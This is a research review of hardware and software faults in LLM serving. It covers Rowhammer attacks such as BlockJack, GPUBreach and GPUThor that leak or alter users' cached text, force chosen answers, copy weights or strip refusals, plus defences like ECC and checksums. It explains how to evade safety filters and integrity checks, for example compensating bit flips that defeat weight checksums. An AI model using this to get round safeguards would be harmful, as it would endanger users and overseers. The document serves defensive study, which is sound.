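| Fault | Anna's blocks | Ben's blocks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | Each answer uses the right text |
| in Anna's row | **3**, 2 | 3, 4 | Anna's answer uses some of Ben's text |
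| in Ben's row | 1, 2 | **1**, 4 | Ben's answer uses some of Anna's text |

If Anna is the attacker, a fault in her own row can expose what Ben wrote, and a fault in Ben's row lets her influence the service's responses to him. Wang and colleagues call the first outcome context disclosure and the second response alteration. In both cases, the program looks for the cached text in the wrong place, while the text itself, the prompts and the model's weights stay intact.

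The attacker's and victim's requests must be in progress at the same time in the same running copy of the serving program, because each copy has its own table and blocks. Rowhammer also requires the attacker to run a program on the physical machine that is handling the victim's request, which an ordinary chatbot customer usually can't do.

### Reading another user's diagnosis

Wang and colleagues emulated the faults in most of their tests. They ran vLLM on a server with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and overwrote an entry in the block table while two requests were in progress.

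In the main example, the victim mentioned having stage 2 lung cancer and asked how to treat it, while the attacker asked how to treat flu. Without the fault, the attacker received advice about rest and fluids, but with it, the attacker's answer expressed sympathy about the lung cancer and discussed surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. The victim's answer did not change, so the victim had no way to notice the leak.

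One wrong entry exposed the victim's text in all seven models tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. This makes sense, because each model was processing valid data in the normal way. However, the paper reports only that disclosure occurred in each model, without giving a success rate over many different pairs of requests.

The leak also depends on which block the wrong entry points to. Besides the user's words, a request contains standard text that marks where each message begins and ends. When the attacker's entry pointed to a block of the victim's standard text, the answer was only the word "I" and revealed nothing. Other combinations produced a refusal, or an answer that mentioned the diagnosis but then began repeating itself.

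A block holds 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words, which is enough to reveal a diagnosis but not a whole conversation. If the leaked text doesn't include a name, the attacker would need other information, such as a list of patients, to work out whose diagnosis it was.

Wang and colleagues also reproduced both outcomes in two other serving programs, SGLang and Sonar, using emulated faults and one small model. In Sonar, as in vLLM, one wrong entry redirected a whole block. SGLang keeps an entry for every token. A single wrong entry was enough when one software component read the entries, but with another component, the researchers exposed the diagnosis by corrupting eight entries, which would be much harder to do with physical bit flips.

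### Medical advice based on someone else's symptoms

To study altered answers, the researchers built 248 scenarios from real messages patients had sent to an online medical service. The scenarios covered 25 complaints, such as chest pain. In the main test, the attacker asked about the same complaint as the victim but described a harmless version of it. The fault made the model read the attacker's symptoms instead of the victim's.

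In one example, the victim reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. Without a fault, the model advised immediate medical attention and mentioned a possible heart attack. The faulted model wrote that the pain seemed related to food and stress, and suggested seeing a health professional without saying it was urgent.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a "covert downgrade" if it recommended less urgent care than the original answer but still seemed to fit the victim's question. Five language models acted as judges. The rate ranged from 5.2 to 41.1 per cent, depending on the model and the judge:

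| Model giving the advice | Lowest rate from any judge | Highest rate from any judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 37.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.2% | 31.9% |

The choice of judge accounts for much of this range. For the smallest Llama model, the highest rate is six times the lowest. The judges agreed more closely on which models were most affected, and all five placed both Gemma models in the top three.

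The researchers had first checked whether each judge could recognise an answer written for a patient with a different complaint. The judges caught between 89.4 and 98.9 per cent of these mismatches. This check was easier than the main test, where both patients have the same complaint, and it did not cover the judges' ratings of urgency. The paper reports no ratings by doctors.

Most downgrades were by one level on a four-level scale of emergency, urgent, routine and benign. These made up 63 per cent of all downgrades according to one judge and 96 per cent according to another.

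The severity of the symptoms the attacker described affected the share of downgraded answers more than their subject did. When the attacker described a harmless problem unrelated to the victim's, the share of downgraded answers changed by less than 2 percentage points, but the share that fitted the victim's question fell by 11 to 19 points. When the attacker described the same complaint in a more serious form, downgrades fell by 8 to 13 points. A specialised medical service would therefore suit an attacker better than a general chatbot, because its users ask similar questions and are less likely to notice a substitution.

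### The physical test used a desktop computer, not a GPU

Wang and colleagues then used Rowhammer to cause the fault physically on different hardware, a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-6400 processor and one 16-gigabyte DDR4 memory module. This platform was already known to be vulnerable. They ran the CPU version of vLLM with the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, and the block table was in the computer's main memory. On a GPU server, vLLM currently keeps the table in GPU memory by default for many models, and the researchers left a physical attack there to future work.

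The researchers ran 20 campaigns of up to 90 minutes each. Disclosure succeeded in 3 of its 10 campaigns and alteration in 8 of its 10. A campaign succeeded if an expected marker appeared in the answer, so the physical test does not measure how often medical advice would become less urgent. Across all campaigns, 70 of 142 attempts changed the table entry to the intended number, and 60 of those also produced the marker. Three of the disclosure campaigns reached the time limit without a suitable bit flip.

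Two conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The researchers paused the serving program during each attempt, and they used a kernel module, which normally requires administrator rights, to put the block table in memory they knew to be vulnerable. In a separate test, a method without the module put the table there in 36 of 302 tries. They didn't use this method in the campaigns because each try took several minutes and every failure meant restarting the service.

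Wang and colleagues also started a fresh copy of the service for each attempt and arranged the requests themselves. Once a service has been running for a while, an attacker may be unable to predict which block holds the victim's text. The fault might then expose a different user's text, alter a different user's answer or have no effect. They did not measure how likely each outcome is.

An accidental fault could mix two users' text in the same way, but the odds are low. The block table in the physical test was 8 kilobytes, or about 65,000 bits. The model's 1.2 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take up about 20 billion bits, so a random flip would be roughly 300,000 times more likely to hit a weight. Even a flip in the table would usually not make an entry point to another user's text, because the test used 512 blocks but stored each block number in 32 bits, and only nine of those bits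 could flip and still leave a valid number. Nobody appears to have measured how often such accidents happen in real services.

The researchers reported the weakness to the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026 and to Sonar's on 24 September. The vLLM team confirmed it as a vulnerability on 22 September, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced it independently on 10 November. Both projects have proposed patches that check block assignments before the program uses them.

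### Bit flips in the cached values

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied a related weakness, in which faults occur in the cached values rather than in the table that points to them. They reported it to vLLM's maintainers on 8 April 2026. The maintainers considered the scenario implausible in current deployments and declined a patch that month.

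The researchers targeted text that many requests share. A company's chatbot usually begins every request with the same instructions, known as a system prompt. vLLM processes these instructions once and reuses the cached copy for every request, so one fault in that copy can affect every user of the chatbot.

Yamamoto and Matsuura emulated single bit flips in 2,400 trials with Qwen3-8B. Flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the answers coherent but changed 20 to 50 per cent of them. Flips in the top exponent bit were much easier to notice, and produced incoherent or repetitive text in 127 of 150 trials. In a separate test, requests that began with different instructions gave exactly the same answers as before. The damage did not fade over 100 successive requests.

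A changed answer can still be correct. In a follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, the same researchers measured how often a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These are the results for flips in the top fraction bit:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% |
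| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault. The trivia figure is probably a little too high because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers with unusual wording.

The follow-up also tested whether flips in a shared system prompt could weaken its rule against giving medical advice, and they rarely did. The researchers sent 100 requests for such advice. With 11 of the 30 flips they tried, the model refused as instructed but then added a medical claim, such as that redness can be a sign of an infection that needs treatment. This happened on only two of the requests, and in 12 of 2,670 answers overall.

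An attacker who chooses the bit can have much more control. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on multiple-choice questions and on sorting questions into categories. Flipping one bit in the cache of a single request made the models give the attacker's chosen answer in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. The fault disappears with that request's cache, so a later check of the weights would find nothing wrong.

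The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights and can choose the bit using a public model of the same architecture. But the victim models tested were adapted from those same public models, so the results don't show that the attack would work on a model with the same architecture but separately trained weights.

The main results came from emulated faults. Al Nahian and colleagues also report physically flipping the chosen bit on an NVIDIA A6000 and getting the intended answer every time, but they don't give the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues describe the hardware test more narrowly, as a separate reproduction of an earlier Rowhammer benchmark.

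None of these experiments revealed a user's text. A bit flip in a cached value distorts one number in the processed form of a passage, while a wrong table entry replaces the passage with another user's intact text. Yamamoto and Matsuura did not study confidentiality, and Al Nahian and colleagues measured only which answer the model chose. Neither team tested whether a damaged cache could make a model repeat its hidden instructions.

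### Getting past a GPU's memory protection

A block table separates users within one program, while a GPU's page tables keep each program's memory separate from the others'. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used physical Rowhammer faults to corrupt a page table on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with ECC turned off. An ordinary user's program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. Finding each usable bit flip took about three hours, but the attack then took less than 20 seconds.

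After that, the attacker needed no more faults and could use ordinary reads and writes. In the researchers' tests, the attacker's and victim's programs shared one GPU by taking turns on it:

| Victim's program | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short encryption routines | Read secret keys | Recovered 44 of 1,000 keys |
| A language-model server | Copied the model's weights | Copied about 16 gigabytes in about 1.5 minutes |
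| Image classifiers | Changed one instruction in library code | Cut accuracy from 57–80% to 0.1% |

The attack also works when programs run on the GPU at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which some operators use to share a GPU between different users' containers (isolated software environments).

#### Encryption keys

The keys belonged to a program that used cuPQC, an NVIDIA library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Each key stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, whereas reading the entire memory took more than ten seconds. The attacker's program therefore had to read a small part of the memory while the key was there, and it succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time. The victim program was example code from the library rather than a real application.

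#### Language-model weights

A model's weights are easier to copy because they stay in memory as long as the service runs. Lin and colleagues tested models with roughly 7 billion weights from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. DeepSteal, by contrast, took days to recover only part of a far smaller model.

The test used public models, so it revealed no secrets, but the attack would copy a private model in the same way. The researchers used the copied data only to identify each model's family, which took about another 15 minutes, and did not rebuild a working model. Rebuilding one would require working out how the weights were arranged in memory, but this should be much easier than filling in missing bits, because the attacker has an exact copy of every weight.

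GPU memory also holds the KV cache of a running service, so the same access would presumably expose its users' text. The paper reports no test of this.

#### Library code

Many AI programs use cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. In the copy of cuBLAS in GPU memory, Lin and colleagues disabled one branch, an instruction that makes a program jump to another part of its code. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell to about 0.1 per cent, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 classes. The classifiers still produced valid-looking answers, their running time changed by less than 7 per cent, and a check of their weights would not have detected the fault.

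Very few branches have this effect. The library code contained 5,436 branches, and the researchers disabled one at random 1,000 times without finding any that ruined all the models. An accidental fault in the code is therefore unlikely to do the same damage.

The classifiers were not safety filters, but a content filter that used the damaged code would probably produce meaningless scores too. It might then let harmful text through, depending on how its program handled those scores. An attacker who can write to all of the GPU's memory could also change as many of a model's weights as they wanted, whereas PrisonBreak was limited in how many it could change. Lin and colleagues did not test either possibility.

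#### Taking over the whole computer

The attack can also spread from the GPU to the rest of the computer. The attacker's program exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain full administrator control. This worked even when the IOMMU, a standard protection that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was on. The attack therefore threatens even a single-user workstation if the user runs an untrusted program.

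Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two other attacks from the same period, GDDRHammer and GeForge. They also flipped bits in GPU page tables to take control of a computer, but they did not work with the IOMMU on.

The physical results in *GPUBreach* come from a single GPU, which the conference's reviewers noted as a concern. On two others, a laptop GPU and a server GPU, Lin and colleagues saw no Rowhammer flips and tested the takeover of the computer with simulated flips. They say the attack does not work when ECC is on, and they do not know whether it works when NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into partitions.

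They reported the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 reward, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

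## How exposed deployed hardware is

Most of the physical attacks on GPUs described so far used the NVIDIA RTX A6000 with error correction (ECC) turned off. Whether these attacks threaten a running AI service depends on which cards its operator uses, how the operator has set them up and who else can run programs on them. The best evidence about accidental faults comes from companies that have searched their own data centres for faulty chips.

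### Rowhammer on GPUs since 2025

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) became the first to flip bits in a graphics card's own memory with Rowhammer, about a decade after researchers began using it on ordinary computer memory. They used an A6000 with error correction (ECC) off, hammered four banks, or sections, of its memory, and found eight bits that would flip. Flipping a single bit in an image classifier's weights was enough to ruin its accuracy. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in January 2025 and published in July.

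An attacker who can flip only eight bits has very little choice, because most attacks need a flip in a particular place. In April 2026, two other teams published GDDRHammer and GeForge, the takeover attacks that need the IOMMU to be off. The teams worked independently of each other, according to Schneier on Security. The number of flips stayed fairly low until August 2026, when the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach published GPUThor.

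In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues compare how many bits each attack flipped on an A6000 with ECC off:

| Attack | Published | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image classifiers |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Took over the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 2026 | 45 | Took over the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Took over the computer, IOMMU off |
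| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Took over the computer, ECC on |

Three other workstation cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, were vulnerable too. The A5000 had the most flips, about 378,000 per gigabyte, compared with about 550,000 in the strongest attacks on ordinary computer memory.

With ECC off, the extra flips cut the time for a complete takeover of the A6000 machine from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method to 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. More flips would probably also help an attack on a model's refusals, since Coalson and colleagues had only ten flippable bits. An attacker who could choose among thousands should come closer to the results Coalson's team got with emulated faults.

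### What ECC still prevents

With ECC on, an attacker needs at least two flips in the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues hammered four of the A6000's memory banks with ECC on, for at least a day each. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to another wrong value. By their figures, the four banks hold about 0.5 GB of the card's 48 GB, so the rest of the memory may contain many more locations where such errors can be caused.

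The researchers could cause about one detected error an hour, and each one forces a reset, which can take 20 minutes in a cloud data centre. These resets mainly disrupt the service, but they could also disable a safety check. If a content filter runs on the card and the service keeps sending output while the filter is down, unfiltered text would reach users until the filter came back.

The same errors can also give an attacker control of the computer. After the GPU detects a double flip, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, which can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable places, and the researchers used double flips to take over a computer whose IOMMU was off. The triple flip caused no crash, and the takeover that used it worked even with the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

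The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on. The researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on. With ECC on, the A5000 would probably do worse than the A6000, since it had most of the double flips and both of the triple flips they found with ECC off.

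ECC still makes it much harder to remove refusal by flipping bits directly in the weights. PrisonBreak's physical attacks needed 19 to 25 flips. With ECC on, single flips have no effect, and a double flip forces a reset, after which the operator loads a clean copy of the model. Only errors like the triple flip would last, and the test found one such error across four banks. An attacker could more realistically corrupt a page table once, as in GPUBreach, and then change the weights with ordinary writes.

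### NVIDIA's advice

NVIDIA first responded to GPU Rowhammer by recommending ECC. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes the company's July 2025 notice, which cited the GPUHammer researchers' finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from several generations, including the Hopper and Blackwell chips used for large models.

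That advice was sound for the attacks known at the time. Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company published a new notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared research computing, summarised the notice for the sites in its network. A driver update does not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. For systems that need more assurance, it recommends its data-centre products.

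NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the computer. The double-flip version of the attack did need the IOMMU off, but Lin and colleagues report that the triple-flip version worked with it on. However, triple flips are much rarer, so enabling the IOMMU still prevents the easier version of the attack.

### ECC settings on rented GPUs

ECC only helps if it is on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues report finding two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. They withheld the names to protect the providers' customers. For *GPUThor*, they rented cards on which customers could not turn ECC on. They also note in *GPUHammer* that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off.

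Operators have a reason to leave ECC off, since on these cards it takes up some memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. But these observations cover only a few providers, and the provider in the GPUThor tests may be one of the two in the GPUBreach study. They show that unprotected cards are on the market, but not how common they are or how many run AI services.

### Server GPUs and high-bandwidth memory

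The largest AI services mostly use server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and H100. None of the GPU attacks described here has flipped a bit in HBM. Lin and colleagues wrote in *GPUBreach* that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on these cards. Their later GPUThor attack produced no flips on the HBM cards, GDDR6X cards or newer GDDR6 cards they tried. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also saw no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e cards.

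Repeated accesses can flip bits in HBM. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues cite tests in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after about 20,000 accesses to a neighbouring row. The older DDR3 memory needed 139,000, and DDR4, which attackers have exploited many times, needed 10,000. Those tests used special equipment that controls the memory chip directly. A program on a GPU, however, has to go through the card's caches and memory controller, and the memory's built-in protection may refresh the neighbouring rows before any bits flip.

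Whether an attack fails therefore depends on the attack method as well as the memory. On the A6000, the number of flips produced rose about 7,000-fold in 13 months, although the hardware had not changed. The same could happen with HBM if someone finds a better method. But newer memory has stronger defences, including error correction inside the memory chip, which could prevent such a rise.

None of these studies has produced even a single bit flip on an A100 or later server GPU. Some press coverage of GPUThor suggested that the A100 might be vulnerable, based on a point made by Lin and colleagues. They note that the A100 and later server GPUs use the same class of ECC as the A6000, so if an attacker managed to produce a triple flip on one of these cards, it could go undetected.

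Some data-centre cards also use GDDR6 memory, however. The A10 is one, and OSG warned its members that their shared pool had included some A10s. NVIDIA has not listed the A10 as vulnerable. A small company serving an 8-billion-weight model is more likely to use a card of this kind than a cluster of H100s, so smaller services may be more exposed.

### Who can run a program on the same GPU

Every attack in the table needs the attacker's program to run on the victim's GPU. Cloud software makes this possible. Lin and colleagues name NVIDIA's GPU Operator and Google Kubernetes Engine as tools that let different users' programs take turns on one GPU. In the GPUBreach tests, the attacker's and victim's programs shared a GPU in this way.

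A company may use these tools to divide its GPUs among its own staff, so their existence does not show that large providers put unrelated customers on the same card. If only staff share a GPU, the attacker would have to be an insider or someone who had broken into an employee's account. The Next Web says time-sharing between users is common in cloud AI services but gives no figures. Without them, nobody can say what fraction of deployed models share a GPU with a program their operator does not control.

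A GPUThor attack can also come from untrusted code that an operator unintentionally runs on its own card, even if the machine has only one user. The Next Web's examples are a downloaded model, a package that a training script installs, and an AI agent working in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Such code has the access GPUThor needs if it can run programs on the GPU.

### Attackers who do not need a fault

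Sceptics can reasonably argue that few real attackers would use this kind of attack. The security company Kaspersky (2026) described GPUThor as only partly effective and this type of attack as "largely theoretical". The attacker has to run a program on the right card, the card has to be vulnerable, and some attacks also require a copy of the model.

Someone with deeper access has easier options than causing a hardware fault, which would only add delay and the risk of a crash. A server administrator can replace the weights file, switch off the content filter or read users' prompts from memory. Someone who can tamper with a model before its release can train it to comply with harmful requests.

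Rowhammer is useful to an attacker between these two positions, who can run an ordinary program on the machine but is not authorised to access the model. Operators rely on the operating system and the GPU to keep such a program away from other users' data, and GPUBreach and GPUThor broke that separation. The sceptical case is therefore strong for a company that rents whole machines and runs only code it trusts, but weak for a shared workstation, a university cluster or a cheap rental service that puts several customers on each GPU.

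### Silent errors in training clusters

Accidental faults do not depend on any of these conditions. The most detailed records come from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looked for silent data corruption while the company trained language models. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of them caused a visible failure.

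That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the system checked only a sample of some calculations, and other methods later found one more faulty GPU.

Other companies' figures are of the same order of magnitude. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's rate is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. It includes only faults that interrupted the job, and most of ByteDance's incidents did not. Counting only visible failures, ByteDance had one per 12 million GPU-hours, but it had three such cases and Meta had six, too few for the difference to mean much.

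The faulty GPUs in Lei and colleagues' study were hard to catch because they usually worked. On one of them, the researchers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the same multiplication 920,000 times. Each wrong result was a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity. Zeros were also common among the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' GPU simulation.

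Standard tests miss many faulty chips. Diagnostic programs from NVIDIA or the GPU supplier found only two of eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined. All eight had passed strict tests before joining the cluster, so their faults were harder to detect than most. One GPU with a memory fault passed every test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

A second ByteDance study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 defective GPUs, some of which may also appear in the first study. Testing before deployment caught a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared in the first two months of use, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year. The supplier's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. Operators therefore can't rely on a test at delivery, or assume that a GPU is reliable because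 it has been in use for a long time.

ByteDance's research found that circuits for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices. A safety filter that computes its score with sigmoid or softmax needs an exponential, which a GPU would normally calculate in one of those function circuits, so a defect there could corrupt the score in the last step. Neither ByteDance study tested a filter.

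In the other finding, one defective GPU got a simple remainder calculation wrong, and the program used the result to look up an entry in a table. The number was outside the table, so the program crashed. If the wrong number had been within range, the program would have fetched the wrong entry and carried on. A serving program also calculates where each user's cached text is stored, and a similar error in that calculation could have the same effect as a bit flip in the block table. Neither of the two ByteDance studies describes such a case.

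Zheng and colleagues say that ECC protected the memory in their cases and that memory was not the source of the corruption. But Lei and colleagues found one GPU whose HBM changed a single bit of a stored value. ECC should have repaired the error but did not respond, and they suspect that it had failed. One case in 18 is too few to estimate a rate, but it is a recorded example of a bit flip in a server GPU's memory getting past error correction.

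### How far the training records apply to inference

All of these rates come from training. Inference often uses the same types of chips, so a fleet of 10,000 GPUs serving users might also develop a silent fault every week or two. That is a rough guess, because inference strains the hardware differently, and Lei and colleagues showed that some faults appear only with certain input values.

Hardware faults are likely to be harder to detect during inference than during training. Training routinely repeats some calculations, so ByteDance's system could compare the two results with little overhead, and this caught 12 of the 18 incidents. Inference normally computes each result only once. Engineers can also be alerted to a fault in training by a sudden jump in the loss curve, which tracks the model's error over time. A service that answers millions of unrelated questions has no comparable single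 measure.

An error can also spread further during training, because thousands of GPUs combine their results at every step and one wrong value can affect the whole model. In inference, a faulty GPU affects only requests it handles, and perhaps only a small share of those, but it may keep producing errors for months. Judging by the experiments with random faults, most of these errors should not change whether the model refuses a request. At a very large service, the tiny share that do could still affect a noticeable number of answers.

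### Software errors that mix up requests

Software corrupts a service's records more often than hardware does. ByteDance's system once raised an alarm for what looked like a hardware fault, but the cause was a bug in the training program, which had written data outside its own memory.

Similar bugs occur in the programs that serve language models. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 KV cache bugs that developers had already fixed, 7 in vLLM and 22 in SGLang. In nine of them, a request had a wrong or outdated entry for one of its blocks, which is what BlockJack caused with a bit flip. The researchers also built a checking tool, which found eight unreported bugs.

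One of the SGLang bugs shows how users' text can get mixed up without a hardware fault. The program had cached a common opening, "It is", in a block of memory for later requests. The bug caused it to mark the block as free while the cache entry for "It is" still pointed there. A second user's request then overwrote the block with "I see". When a third user's request began with "It is", the model read the second user's text instead.

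Cheong and colleagues reproduced all 29 bugs, but they don't report how often any of them affected real users. Many occurred only with particular models and settings. The list shows that such errors get into widely used software and can persist because they don't cause crashes.

An attacker can exploit some of these bugs from outside. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, sent vLLM and SGLang large numbers of overlapping requests with varied timing and looked for odd results. They found 15 potential flaws, and the developers have confirmed ten. Seven of those ten broke the separation between requests or corrupted the stored data. In one case, a user received an answer that stated, without hedging, a wrong value from somebody else's request.

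The requests were all valid, and the attacker needed only an ordinary customer's access, which is not enough for BlockJack. An attacker who wanted other users' text would try the software first. But developers can fix the bugs with an update, while a vulnerable memory chip stays vulnerable until someone replaces it.

### Why the lack of known incidents is weak evidence

None of the operators' records described here includes a hardware fault that let a harmful answer through or exposed a user's text. When GPUHammer appeared in July 2025, TechSpot reported that nobody was actively exploiting it. This is somewhat reassuring, though less than it may seem.

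A fault of this kind would be hard to recognise. Language models sometimes answer harmful requests even when the hardware works correctly, so an operator who saw such an answer would look for a clever prompt or a flaw in the training. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers who knew something was wrong but still spent days or weeks searching for a software bug before they suspected a chip. If a model chooses its words partly at random, repeating the request may not reproduce the answer even on the same GPU.

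The physical evidence can also disappear. Restarting the service loads clean weights and a new block table, which removes any flipped bits. With ECC off, the card keeps no record of memory errors. With ECC on, the A6000 recorded the triple flip as a successful repair. The victim of a BlockJack leak wouldn't notice anything to report, because their own answer doesn't change.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. GPUThor crashed an ECC-protected card about once an hour while searching for bit flips. An operator who monitors resets should notice that, so a large campaign against such cards would probably have come to light. A quiet attack on a rented card with ECC off might not have been noticed or reported. The strongest methods are also very new. The Toronto group planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, and few attackers could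 have used it before then.

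## Tests of defences

Users may never report a hardware fault, so a useful defence has to prevent the fault or find it by checking the data. Researchers have tested defences for memory, model weights and the records that keep users' data separate, but most protect only one of these. For example, a checksum on the weights does not detect a corrupted block table.

### Error correction and its cost

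ECC covers everything in a GPU's memory, including weights, program code, page tables and cached text. It corrects one flipped bit in each protected group and detects two. Lin and colleagues showed with GPUThor that three or more can get past it.

Workstation cards with GDDR memory keep the check bits in the same memory as the data, where they take up about 6 per cent of the space. On a 48-gigabyte A6000, that is nearly 3 gigabytes, enough for almost 1.5 billion half-precision weights. Reading the check bits also takes time. In their GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues found that this reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12 per cent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

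ECC repairs isolated accidental flips without any action by the operator. It can also help detect an attack. Wang and colleagues, who devised BlockJack, note that recent studies of GPU Rowhammer recommend monitoring corrected errors. Single flips are far more common than double or triple ones, so an attacker searching for the rarer kinds would probably cause a burst of corrections first.

Horvath and colleagues point out that the AI chips in robots and other small devices often lack ECC, which leaves software checks as the main option.

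### Comparing weights with a clean copy

A checksum is a short number computed from a larger block of data. The operator computes it while the weights are known to be correct, stores it somewhere safe and recomputes it later. The simplest checksum is a sum. For example, the weights 8, −3 and 7 add up to 12. If a bit flip turns the 7 into a 3, the recomputed sum is 8, which reveals the fault.

An attacker can get past a plain-sum check by flipping a second bit. Changing the 8 to a 12 brings the total back to 12, although two weights are now wrong. *Rotated Robustness* used this kind of compensating flip against RADAR, an earlier defence that keeps a checksum for each group of weights. In three language models, two coordinated flips reproduced a ruinous one-bit fault without changing the checksum.

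A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 closes this gap, because nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same hash, but it takes longer to compute. *BridgeHammer* (2026), a study of Rowhammer on processors with built-in graphics, reports a median hashing time of 2.4 milliseconds for an image classifier with 262 kilobytes of weights and 206 milliseconds for one with 24 megabytes. Because the time grows in proportion to the size of the model, hashing an 8-billion-weight model in half precision would take about two minutes at the same speed.

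A better implementation should be much faster, since a GPU already reads all of a typical model's weights for every token it generates. The *BridgeHammer* prototype also checks the weights only once, when the operator deploys the model, so it would miss any later bit flip.

To save time, Horvath and colleagues suggest hashing only the layers most important to refusal, or running the check while the device is idle. They didn't test either idea. If only some layers are protected, an attacker can look for useful bits in the others. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tests for this correctly. It excludes the protected weights and repeats the whole search for damaging flips, instead of replaying flips chosen before the defence existed.

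After finding a mismatch, the operator can reload the model, but reloading doesn't repair a defective chip or a vulnerable memory cell, so the fault can return.

### LM-Fix

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects faults from the model's own output. The operator runs a fixed test text through the clean model and stores the last layer's output. The system later runs the same text again, and any difference in that output indicates a fault.

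In the strictest setting, this test runs after the model has written a reply but before the user receives it. If the test fails, the system repairs the model and generates the reply again.

The researchers emulated 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten models. The table gives results for four of these models. Each cell shows the share of flips that the test found, followed by the extra running time from testing after every reply of up to 200 tokens.

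| Model | 1-token test | 200-token test | 1,000-token test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, INT8 | 34.8% / 0.5% | 99.8% / 1.4% | 99.9% / 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.1% / 0.5% | 97.1% / 2.2% | 99.2% / 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% / 0.5% | 93.6% / 4.0% | 98.1% / 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% / 0.4% | 91.1% / 1.0% | 97.7% / 3.5% |

Using a longer text reveals more flips, probably because each wrong weight has more chances to change the result. Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text.

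The test is more likely to detect a fault when several bits have flipped. With Llama 3.1 8B, it misses a single random flip 6.4 per cent of the time, so if five flips were independent, it would miss all five only about once in a million attempts.

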